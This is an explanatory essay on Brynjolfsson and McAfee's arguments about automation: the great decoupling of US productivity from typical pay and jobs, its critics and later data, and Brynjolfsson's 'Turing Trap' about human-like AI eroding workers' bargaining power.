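# Brynjolfsson and McAfee on automation: the two books, the great decoupling and the Turing Trap

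## The argument of "Race Against the Machine" and "The Second Machine Age"

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee study what computers do to companies and to work. In 2011, when both were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they published a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*, and in 2014 a longer book, *The Second Machine Age*. In both, they argue that digital technology enriches the economy as a whole but can leave many workers no better off, or worse off. They gave the name "great decoupling" to the resulting gap between productivity on one side and jobs and typical incomes on the other. In a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson extended the argument to artificial intelligence (AI) built to imitate people, which he warned would replace workers and take away their bargaining power.

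In this debate, automation means using a machine to do a task that a person was doing. Augmentation means using a machine to let people do more, or do things they could not do before. Economists call a machine a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labor, and a complement if it raises that demand.

A single machine can be several of these things at once. Kiva robots fetch racks of goods in warehouses, automating the walking that could take up 70 percent of a worker's time, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013). A warehouse with the robots can handle up to four times as many orders. The robots may well be complements for the people who pack the boxes, because a retailer with cheaper shipping can sell more and need more packers. Whether the warehouse ends up with more jobs or fewer depends on how much more its customers buy.

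### A recovery without hiring

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee planned a happier book called "The Digital Frontier", but changed course when the job market failed to recover from the recession of 2007 to 2009. In *Race Against The Machine*, their summary of the finished e-book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) were puzzled that companies were growing, earning profits and buying equipment but not hiring, since these usually happen together. US unemployment rose by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009, the largest increase of the postwar period. By 2010, layoffs had returned to normal and companies' investment in equipment and software was back to 95 percent of its historical peak.

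Analysts offered three explanations. The first was weak demand, meaning that the economy was growing too slowly to put people back to work, as happens after a bad recession. The second was stagnation, a long decline in the country's ability to produce ideas that raise productivity. The third and least respected was the "end of work", named after Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book, which argued that machines were pushing millions of people out of jobs in every sector. Low unemployment from the 1980s to 2007 had done much to discredit this idea.

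Brynjolfsson and McAfee proposed a "Great Restructuring" instead. They accepted that weak demand was part of the problem. They agreed with the stagnationists that median income (the income of the household in the middle of the distribution) had stopped growing robustly, but gave the opposite reason, that innovation had sped up so much that it left people behind. They also agreed with Rifkin that computers were changing work deeply, but did not share his pessimism. They thought some human skills were worth more than ever, while others had become worthless.

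This argument was at best half right about the jobless recovery. Hiring recovered slowly, and US unemployment fell below 4 percent in 2018, roughly as the weak-demand explanation would predict. But the claim about skills and pay does not depend on that recovery, and it is the part Brynjolfsson and McAfee built on in 2014.

### Why they expected faster change

They began their case for acceleration with a failed forecast, in a chapter excerpted in *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, from the Boston radio station WBUR. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given driving in traffic as an example of a task that computers could not take over, because nobody could write down the rules for it. That year the best vehicle in a driverless race through the Mojave Desert covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile route. Six years later Google announced that its modified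 Toyotas had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the challenge had "largely been met", which was right about the direction but early by about a decade.

They attributed the speed to repeated doubling. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually put at 18 months. To illustrate doubling, they borrowed a story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares he has 2^32 − 1 grains, about 4.3 billion, which is the crop of one large field. The 33rd square alone holds more rice than the first 32 combined. After all 64 he has 2^64 − 1 grains, about 18 billion billion. The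 technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger, reviewing the e-book in 2011, put that at roughly 1,000 times the world's rice production in 2010.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee started counting squares for computing from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis added information technology as a category of business investment. Thirty-two doublings of 18 months take 48 years, so business computing reached the second half of the board in 2006. They acknowledged that this date is approximate, and a two-year doubling period would move it to 2022. Square 33 is also not a turning point, since the percentage growth is the same on every square, and a chip with twice the transistors is not twice as useful to an employer. The story does support the claim that people who judge a steady doubling by the amounts they have seen so far will keep underestimating it.

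Two further mechanisms, copying and recombination, turn cheap computing into economic change. A company that has written a program can deliver it to millions of users at almost no extra cost, which is not true of a car or a haircut. Recombination matters because inventors mostly build new things out of existing ones. Digital building blocks do not wear out with use, so the stock of possible combinations only grows. Ten building blocks make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought that even if technology froze, entrepreneurs would never run out of combinations to try. Most combinations are useless, however, and somebody has to find the good ones. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose model of recombination they used in 2014, argued that the limit to growth is the capacity to sift ideas and develop them.

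### Bounty and spread

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the two sides of their argument "bounty" and "spread." Bounty is the growing volume, variety and quality of what the economy produces, along with its falling cost. Spread is the growing difference between people in income, wealth and prospects. They rejected the argument that bounty makes spread harmless by giving even poor people phones and free access to an encyclopedia. Median household income had fallen in absolute terms since 1999, and free software does not pay for housing, health care or college.

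Brynjolfsson and McAfee traced the spread to three divides: between skilled and unskilled workers, between capital and labor, and between superstars and everyone else. TurboTax, a $49 tax program, is an example of all three. In *How Innovation Could Leave The Typical Worker Behind*, an excerpt published by Talking Points Memo, they overhear a businessman boasting that he has replaced his tax preparer with the program, which he finds quicker and more accurate. The bounty is that he and millions of other customers are better off, but the jobs and incomes of tens of thousands of tax preparers are under threat.

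The skill divide arises because a small number of designers and engineers can write and update a program like TurboTax, and demand for them rises while demand for tax preparers falls. Economists call this skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises the demand for educated workers relative to others. The term fits TurboTax a little loosely because preparing taxes also takes training. The divide in this case is between people with the skills to build the program and tax preparers, whose skills it copies.

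The same sale moves income from labor to capital. Most of what a customer paid a preparer was for somebody's work, whereas most of the $49 goes to the company that owns the software, because one more tax return takes almost no labor.

Cheap copying then produces superstars. A human tax preparer can serve only so many clients in a season, which leaves customers for the thousandth-best preparer in the country. A program has no such limit, so the best or best-known one can take most of the market. One of TurboTax's creators became a billionaire. The example makes the mechanism clear, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee chose it because it fits, so it doesn't show how much of the economy works this way.

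### Three routes to technological unemployment

A shortage of jobs is a separate problem from unequal pay. Most economists think the fear of permanent technological unemployment is mistaken, and two centuries of evidence support them. "We never have run out of jobs," the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz told MIT Technology Review. The usual theory is that machines cut costs, which lowers prices, so people buy more, which creates work. In chapter 11 of *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee described three ways this process could fail.

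Demand may not grow enough to preserve jobs as prices fall. Suppose productivity in an industry rises by a factor of g, prices fall in proportion, and demand has an elasticity of e, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about e percent. Sales then grow by a factor of g^e, while each unit takes 1/g as much labor, so employment changes by a factor of g^(e − 1). If productivity doubles and e is 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent. If e is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's example was artificial lighting, because people need only so much of it. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, found that manufacturing employment grew for more than a century, even where technology advanced fast, because demand was highly elastic, and shrank once demand became inelastic.

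This route is implausible for the economy as a whole. People who spend less on lamps spend more on other things, and workers can move to the industries that produce them. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 without a matching rise in unemployment.

Workers may adjust too slowly, however. John Maynard Keynes, who made the term "technological unemployment" famous in 1930, used it to describe an economy that destroys jobs faster than it finds new uses for people. Workers recover from one such shock with time, but they may not recover from a continuous series if each shock arrives before they have finished retraining after the last. In *Are we heading for technological unemployment?*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, the philosopher John Danaher imagined telling his children to train as software engineers, only for machines to be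 better at it by the time they had learned.

The remaining way automation could cause lasting unemployment is by lowering wages. In a textbook market, anyone can find work if the wage falls far enough. But if a machine does a clerk's job for the equivalent of $4 an hour, no employer will pay the clerk much more than that for the same output, and $4 is below the legal minimum and below what most Americans would accept. The clerk is then out of work for good unless somebody thinks of other work for her to do. Danaher explained the danger from inequality differently, arguing that new markets may open, but companies such as WhatsApp can serve nearly the whole world with very few employees.

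The wage route is the most serious of the three because it worsens over time as machines keep getting cheaper. The other two ease as spending shifts to new products and workers eventually retrain. Brynjolfsson and McAfee took the wage route to its extreme in a thought experiment about androids, which Brynjolfsson returned to in "The Turing Trap".

### Racing with machines

Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised competing "with" machines, not against them, by finding work in which computers complement people and organizing companies around it. In 2011 they urged entrepreneurs to invent business models that combine cheap technology with the growing number of mid-skilled workers looking for jobs, and they urged schools to turn out people who can use the technology. The United States had fallen from first to tenth in the share of its citizens with college degrees, and they hoped digital teaching would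 let educators test methods quickly and copy the ones that worked.

In 2014 they added a longer list of recommendations for governments, most of it familiar to economists of either party: better-paid and more accountable teachers, support for startups, basic research, roads and networks, more skilled immigration, and taxes on pollution and on income that comes from scarcity instead of effort. For a more distant future, with much less demand for labor, they considered a basic income, a payment to everyone regardless of work. But they preferred a negative income tax, because they thought people need work for more than money. Under this tax, the government pays people who earn less than a threshold part of the difference, so they still end up with more money when they earn more. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone who earns nothing receives $10,000, and someone who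 earns $10,000 receives $5,000 and ends up with $15,000.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's best evidence for racing with machines came from freestyle chess tournaments, where players could use any computers they liked. In chapter 12 of *The Second Machine Age*, they quoted the former world champion Garry Kasparov's account of a 2005 event. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters and stronger machines because they were better at managing their programs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), such human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

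That advantage has since almost disappeared. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish augmentation, the team's performance minus the human's, from synergy, the team's performance minus that of the better partner. If a good amateur rated 2,000 and an engine rated 3,500 play together at 3,490, augmentation is 1,490 points but synergy is minus 10, so the engine would do better alone. A 2024 meta-analysis they cite, of human-AI experiments in general, found augmentation on average but no synergy. They add that when the engine is far stronger, a person has few chances to improve its choice and many to spoil it.

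Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may legally consult engines, is the nearest thing to a continuing test. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, showed games from before the latest engines that he won by finding moves the programs of the time had missed. When he won the 32nd world championship, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws in the 33rd final. The only 10 wins came about because a player died, and ten people shared the title. Tani (2026), in a report of the same title, wrote that 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws.

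Another possible cause of so many draws is that chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so near the top there may be no room for a human or a machine to add anything. But in *Modeling the Centaur*, researchers paired an engine with a program trained to imitate human players and found that the team could in principle gain from choosing well between their moves. A trained network made that choice better than a chess expert did, which weakens the case for having a human manage the team.

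A chess tournament rewards only the best move, but an employer also considers cost. Someone who is worse than the machine at everything can therefore still find work if machine time is scarce and better spent elsewhere, which economists call comparative advantage. This protects the worker's job more than their pay, because the price of machine time still limits what an employer will offer. If that price keeps falling, the worker again risks unemployment through falling wages.

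### The forecast of lasting human strengths

To race with machines, people need some idea of what they will stay good at. In 2011 Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed to physical work, such as gardening, plumbing and nursing, and wrote that computers had "little creative ability" and were "lousy general problem solvers". In 2014 they recommended that people cultivate new ideas, broad pattern recognition and complex communication. They wrote that no one had yet seen "a truly creative machine" and that attempts to make software that writes good software had failed.

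That part of the forecast lasted about a decade. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's model, Claude, and a computer has checked every step. In programming, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. That score leaves plenty for human programmers to do, but it is far from failure.

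Alpöge was racing with a machine in the sense Brynjolfsson and McAfee meant, and it worked. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So their advice still holds for a person deciding how to work this year, but it is a much weaker guide to what to study, because an education takes longer than people's advantages over machines now last. A child who entered kindergarten when *The Second Machine Age* came out is now in the last year of high school, and machines can already do part of the creative work and the programming that the book treated as beyond them.

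## The great decoupling: how far US productivity and typical pay separated, and why

The great decoupling began as a chart of four US series. In his slides *A Wicked Flip?*, McAfee set each series to 100 in 1947 and followed it to 2012. Two of the series measure what the economy produces. These are labor productivity (output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation) and gross domestic product (GDP) per head. The other two are the number of private-sector jobs and median family income.

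For about three decades, productivity, GDP per head, employment and median income rose nearly together. Median income fell behind first, when its growth "began to sputter" in the 1980s, as Brynjolfsson said in *The Great Decoupling*, an interview with him and McAfee (Bernstein and Raman, 2015). Employment kept up until the end of the 1990s and then flattened, while productivity and GDP per head continued to climb. In *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, a 2012 article in The Christian Science Monitor, Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrowed the name "jaws of the snake" for the widening gap and predicted that the decoupling was "not going to reverse course".

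The jobs line is the weakest part of this chart. Productivity is a ratio, whereas employment is a head count that depends on how many people are available to work. In the decades after 1947 the baby boomers grew up and women took paid jobs in large numbers, and neither change could go on forever. Employment and productivity grew at the same pace for so long partly by luck, so their separation is poor evidence that machines were taking jobs.

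Hourly pay makes a better comparison because productivity can also be measured per hour. In the book excerpt in Talking Points Memo, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that productivity grew by 1.56 percent a year from 1973 to 2011 and the median hourly wage by 0.1 percent. At those rates, over 38 years, output per hour rose by about 80 percent (1.0156^38 = 1.80) and the median wage by about 4 percent (1.001^38 = 1.04).

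They also wrote that median household income, adjusted for inflation, fell from $54,932 in 1999 to $50,054 in 2011. That 9 percent drop is steeper than the underlying trend because it is measured from the top of a boom to the aftermath of a deep recession.

### What the gap consists of

The size of the gap depends on what counts as pay. Wages leave out benefits such as employers' payments for health insurance, which have become a growing share of what employers spend on workers. Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, included benefits in *Understanding the wedge between productivity and median compensation growth* (2012). He found that median hourly compensation rose 10.7 percent from 1973 to 2011, while the median wage rose 4.0 percent.

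Household income can change even when nobody's hourly pay does. It rises when a second person in the home takes a job and falls when someone loses one. It also includes income that is not pay, such as interest and pensions.

The choice of price index matters as much as the choice of pay measure. In a VoxEU column on their 2017 paper *Productivity and Pay*, the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers put the rise in median compensation from 1973 to 2016 at about 11 percent using one standard index of consumer prices and about 26 percent using another. Productivity rose by 75 percent over the same years, so there is a gap with either index, but people can make it look smaller or larger by choosing between them.

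An accounting identity splits the gap into three parts:

productivity growth − real median pay growth = growth of (mean pay / median pay) − growth of the labor share + growth of (consumer prices / output prices)

This holds by definition (exactly for logarithmic growth rates, approximately for small percentages). The labor share is the fraction of the value of output that goes to workers, so mean hourly pay equals the labor share times the value of output per hour. Productivity is that value per hour divided by the prices of what the economy produces, while real pay is hourly pay divided by the prices of what workers buy.

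The first term is inequality among workers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee illustrated it with ten bank tellers in a bar, each earning $30,000. When the bank's chief executive, who earns $3 million, walks in, the mean income rises to $300,000 but the median stays at $30,000.

The labor share has a minus sign because the gap widens when the share falls. If a company pays its workers $64 of every $100 of output one year and $53 some years later, pay has grown more slowly than output, even if all the workers are paid equally.

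The price term arises because workers don't buy the same mix of things they make. American companies produce a lot of machinery and software, which have become cheaper relative to rent and medical care. So even when a worker's pay rises as fast as the value of what she produces, its purchasing power can grow more slowly than her productivity.

Mishel's calculations, in a table from the Economic Policy Institute, divide the gap between productivity and median hourly compensation as follows:

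| | 1973–2011 | 2000–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, in percentage points a year | 1.29 | 1.52 |
| Part due to inequality of compensation | 46.9% | 38.9% |
| Part due to the falling labor share | 19.0% | 45.3% |
| Part due to consumer prices outpacing output prices | 34.0% | 15.8% |

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that median incomes lagged "primarily because of increases in inequality". That is right if inequality includes the division between labor and capital, since the two together make up about two-thirds of the gap and prices make up the rest. After 2000, the labor share became the largest of the three parts.

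The economist Matthew Rognlie, quoted in The Money Illusion's *Pay/productivity gap graphs are nonsense*, pointed out that nobody has measured the productivity of the median worker, which is a problem for all such comparisons. If the output of highly paid workers grew faster than everyone else's, the median worker might still be earning what his work is worth. In a 2015 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens and Mishel defended the comparison as a measure of whether the income from an average hour of work reaches typical workers. It does measure that, but it can't show that employers underpay them.

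### Was technology the main cause?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accepted that tax policy, globalization and offshoring mattered, but they argued that technology was the underlying force, largely because the trends were so widespread. Inequality had grown over 30 years in Sweden, Finland and Germany, whose ideas about how to treat workers were very different from America's. McAfee told Bernstein and Raman that the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman had found a falling labor share in 42 of 59 countries, including China, India and Mexico. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed the decline to information technology, which made equipment cheaper and led companies to buy more of it instead of hiring.

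The movement of jobs abroad does not easily explain that pattern alone, because labor's share should have risen in the countries that received the jobs. Brynjolfsson cited an estimate that Chinese competition explained only about a quarter of the fall in American factory employment. He and McAfee also argued that factory employment had fallen in China too, although China's state-owned companies shed millions of workers in the late 1990s for reasons that had little to do with robots. Common trends suggest a common cause, but many of these countries also opened to trade and saw their unions weaken in the same decades.

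In *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming* (2014), Mishel thought the claim about jobs was Brynjolfsson and McAfee's weakest. Hours worked grow at the rate of output growth minus productivity growth, so an economy that becomes 2 percent more productive must grow by more than 2 percent to add work. Mishel thought the American economy grew too slowly to add work in the 2000s because two asset bubbles burst and the government responded inadequately. The arithmetic doesn't show why output grew slowly, but the later recovery in employment fits his explanation better than Brynjolfsson and McAfee's.

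Mishel also criticized their use of skill-biased technical change. He found two versions of it in the book. In the first, workers gain more the more schooling they have. In the second, computers take over routine work in the middle of the pay scale, such as bookkeeping, and leave room for growth above and below. Low-paid workers should fall behind middle-paid workers in the first version but gain on them in the second, so Mishel argued that the two could not both be true.

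Both could be true in different decades, but his figures for the 2000s fit neither. The wage gap between college graduates and other workers had widened by only 5 percentage points since 1995, after widening about three times as much in the previous 16 years. Occupations that use abstract reasoning did not expand between 2000 and 2009, and graduates' wages had been flat for a decade. If digital technology were driving inequality by raising demand for educated workers, the effect should have been strongest in those years.

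Mishel and Bivens estimated that executives and people in the financial sector accounted for two-thirds of the increase in incomes at the very top. These people receive stock options and bonuses, so their incomes rise and fall with the stock market. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had attributed the rise in executive pay partly to the growing size of companies. Mishel replied that companies had grown for decades before executive pay began rising sharply.

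The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines* argued that the decoupling had begun more than 30 years earlier, not in the late 1990s. It also objected to using labor productivity as the measure. Labor productivity rises with better technology, but also when companies buy more equipment or lay off their least skilled workers, as many did in the recession. Total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labor, comes closer to measuring technology. Private employment grew at the same rate as total factor productivity until about 1980 and faster afterward, the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and McAfee described.

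This is a good reason not to treat labor productivity as a measure of technological progress. But the new chart has the same defect as the old one, because it also compares a head count with an efficiency measure. The date of the split also depends on the series. The typical worker's hourly pay separated from productivity around 1973, family income in the 1980s, and employment in the late 1990s. Cheap computers arrived too late to explain the first split, so they can't be the single cause of all three.

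### Whether productivity still raises pay

Typical pay can grow more slowly than productivity and still respond to it, if productivity pushes pay up while something else pushes it down. To test this, Stansbury and Summers looked at whether pay grew faster in the years when productivity did, using changes over periods of one to five years. Since 1973, an extra percentage point of productivity growth has gone with two-thirds of a point to one point more growth in median compensation, and 0.4 to 0.7 of a point more for production and nonsupervisory workers. By this evidence "decoupling" is the wrong word, because typical pay still responds to productivity, though from a lower base rate of growth.

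They estimated that the median worker would have earned about 33 percent more in 2016 if the ratio of mean to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level, and about 41 percent more if productivity had kept growing as fast as it did from 1949 to 1973.

Stansbury and Summers also used their data to test the technological explanation. If faster technical progress causes inequality, they reasoned, inequality should grow fastest when productivity does. They found that productivity growth had no significant relationship with the ratio of mean to median pay, and very little with the labor share. Inequality grew faster in the two periods of slow productivity growth, 1973 to 1996 and 2003 to 2014.

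That is evidence against explanations in which technology makes the economy much more productive and more unequal at the same time. It is weaker evidence against explanations in which automation replaces workers but saves their employers only a little money. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied this kind of automation in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over, based on which groups did routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The groups that lost the most tasks had the worst wage growth, and this relationship held after Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for declining unions and companies' market power. Those groups' poor wage growth accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US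 wage structure between 1980 and 2016. In their model, large changes in inequality can accompany modest productivity gains.

This is the best evidence that Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right to blame technology, but it doesn't show that automation caused 50 to 70 percent of the great decoupling. The estimate covers differences in pay between groups of workers, which belong to the first term of the identity. It leaves out differences within groups, including most of what happened to pay at the very top, and it doesn't measure the price term.

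### The missing productivity boom

Soon after *The Second Machine Age* appeared, the productivity half of the decoupling began to look doubtful. In 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee had described productivity growth as strong in most years since the 1990s. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) put it at only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. *Understanding and addressing the modern productivity paradox* later estimated that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at the earlier rate.

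Brynjolfsson and his colleagues considered four explanations, which Wladawsky-Berger summarized. The new technologies might be less useful than people hoped. Statistics might miss their benefits; for example, using a free encyclopedia adds nothing to GDP. A few leading companies might be keeping the gains. Or the gains might take a long time, because companies must first reorganize around the technology.

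They preferred the last explanation, delay. Statisticians had always missed some benefits of new products, so mismeasurement alone could not explain a slowdown. Delay had a precedent. Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman that American productivity growth was low from 1906 to 1928, while businesses were adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine, and soared in later decades. He calls this pattern a J-curve. A company spends money and working hours on new processes and training that produce little at first, so measured productivity may dip before it rises.

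The explanation accounts for the slowdown, but if computers had not yet done much for output by 2016, they are harder to blame for the stagnation of pay over the preceding 40 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo's kind of automation could have held down pay while adding little to output, but that would mean much less bounty than Brynjolfsson and McAfee described.

### Incomes and productivity since 2014

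The prediction that the decoupling would not reverse failed within a few years, at least for household income. According to Rugaber (2025), in *The average American hasn't gotten any richer over the last 5 years*, median household income rose 21 percent after inflation from 2014 to 2019. That is nearly 4 percent a year, well above productivity growth. Falling unemployment helped, since more members of each household had work.

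Median household income then stalled, and the 2024 figure was not statistically different from that of 2019, according to *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026). In 2025 the median rose by 2.6 percent to $87,460, the highest since the series began in 1967, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). (The book's $54,932 is in older dollars, so the two amounts are not comparable.) Lower earners still lost ground that year, as Contreras reported in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (2026).

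Productivity growth has meanwhile recovered. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew by 2.3 percent in 2025 and has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth of 2.2 percent a year adds up to about 14 percent over six years, while median household income rose by about 3 percent between 2019 and 2025, so on this measure the gap is widening again.

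Average real hourly compensation also lagged productivity from 2022 to 2025, rising by 3.7 percent while productivity rose by 7.7 percent. This average includes executives' earnings, so unequal pay among workers cannot explain the difference, which must come from changes in the labor share and prices.

The labor share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In early 2000 it was 63.9 percent (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). If workers still received that share of today's output, their average pay would be about a fifth higher. Not all of the difference has become profit, because companies spend part of their output replacing worn-out equipment and outdated software. AI can't explain most of the fall, because the share had mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income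 falls to a new low*).

Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses have grown slowly, by 0.4 percent a year since 2019 and by 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026), though he expected effects on entry-level jobs.

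### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon of Northwestern University $400 that productivity in US nonfarm businesses will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. McAfee recounts in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) that Gordon considered this unlikely because growth had averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Gordon argues that recent inventions matter less than those of a century ago. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he said smartphones and apps are minor compared with having "trucks instead of horses".

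Brynjolfsson is ahead, because productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent for almost seven years, and roughly 1 percent a year until the end of 2029 would be enough for him to win. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, answering *Will private nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, gave him a 66 percent chance in August 2026. That seems low given his lead, although data revisions or a recession could still make him lose.

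The terms do not require AI to be the cause. Brynjolfsson argues that the economy is moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, however, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. It grew by only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025.

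## The Turing Trap: how human-like AI could weaken workers' bargaining power

Brynjolfsson's argument about AI grew out of a thought experiment in *The Second Machine Age*. In *Into The Future*, an extract from the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine that a company introduces androids that can do everything a human worker can, including building more androids. They are cheap to buy and cost almost nothing to run. Output soars, and competition pushes prices down toward the cost of raw materials. Employers replace nearly everyone. All the income goes to people who own androids, other capital or natural resources, and everyone else has only their labor to sell, which is worthless.

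In a variation, the androids can do everything except cook. People still work as cooks, but so many want the job that wages fall for all but a few superstar chefs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee assume that the total hours of cooking stay the same, which is doubtful, because the androids' owners would be rich enough to eat out more. Still, the example shows that a skill machines lack protects a worker's pay only if few other people have it.

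The android experiment is about income. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) considered a similar, fully automated economy and also asked a political question: how much power would people have if nobody needed their work?

### From imitation to the trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence: a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have been pursuing this goal ever since, whether or not they say so. He calls the result "human-like" AI rather than "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but is useless at nearly everything else.

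AI that copies what people can do gives employers a substitute for workers, though it can rarely take over a whole job. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in none. AI has improved a lot since then, but employers may still need a worker who does even one task that the machine can't do.

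Workers can lose bargaining power before a machine replaces anyone. Suppose a technician and her employer produce $100 an hour together, the employer would produce nothing without her, and her next-best job pays $20. They gain $80 by working together, and if they split it equally, she earns $60. Then a machine that can do her work for $70 an hour comes on the market. The employer could now make $30 without her, so working together gains them only $50, and her pay falls to $45 even if the employer never buys the machine. If the machine costs $30 an hour instead, her pay falls to $25.

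As more workers lose bargaining power, a larger share of income goes to the people who own the technology, and Brynjolfsson expects political power to follow wealth. He and the economist Zoë Hitzig later described several ways this could happen in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They point out that large companies can afford more lobbying, and that companies whose AI systems search and summarize the news can influence public debate. They add that people might invest less in education if it pays less, which could weaken their participation in politics.

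People are trapped when they have lost both their economic position and the political power they would need to recover it. This is why redistribution doesn't reassure Brynjolfsson. A fully automated economy could in principle provide everyone with a good income, but the recipients would depend on the decisions of those who control the technology. If the payments shrank, the recipients would have no leverage to restore them by striking, because nobody would need their work.

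Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade. Economists proposed that countries open their markets, become richer and compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not provide the compensation. This is a good reason to distrust such promises but a poor example of a trap, because the losers' anger helped bring back tariffs. Retired people also have little labor to withhold, yet they have defended their public pensions for generations by voting. For the trap to hold, concentrated wealth would have to weaken elections as well as wages, and Brynjolfsson offers much less evidence for the effect on elections.

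### Who owns what workers know

Knowledge links the economic and political halves of the argument. Most of the knowledge businesses use has always been in people's heads. No one could hold more than a small part of it, so companies had to spread decisions among many people. An employer can't take this knowledge from a worker or legally own it, but once someone has written it down or trained a machine on it, a company can own it, copy it and collect it in one place.

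Brynjolfsson explains why this matters with the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. No contract can cover everything that might happen. When something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an asset essential to production can bargain. A worker with indispensable knowledge controls such an asset, so she can insist on higher pay and a say in decisions.

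*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) shows knowledge moving in this way in customer support. The researchers followed 5,172 agents as they got access to an AI assistant that suggests replies, which the agents can use or ignore. Because some agents got it earlier than others, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

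In the working paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found signs that the assistant was spreading the best practices of the more skilled agents. If so, knowledge that experts had built up through practice was now in a program, and their advantage over newcomers had shrunk. A newcomer is more productive with the program but may not have more bargaining power, since the next newcomer can use it too. The study measured productivity, so any effect on bargaining power is an inference.

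Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the argument about knowledge into a formal model. A headquarters works with two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. A café's ovens are useless without knowledge of what the neighborhood likes to eat. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and afterward they divide the proceeds. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the business, averaged over all the orders in which the three could join.

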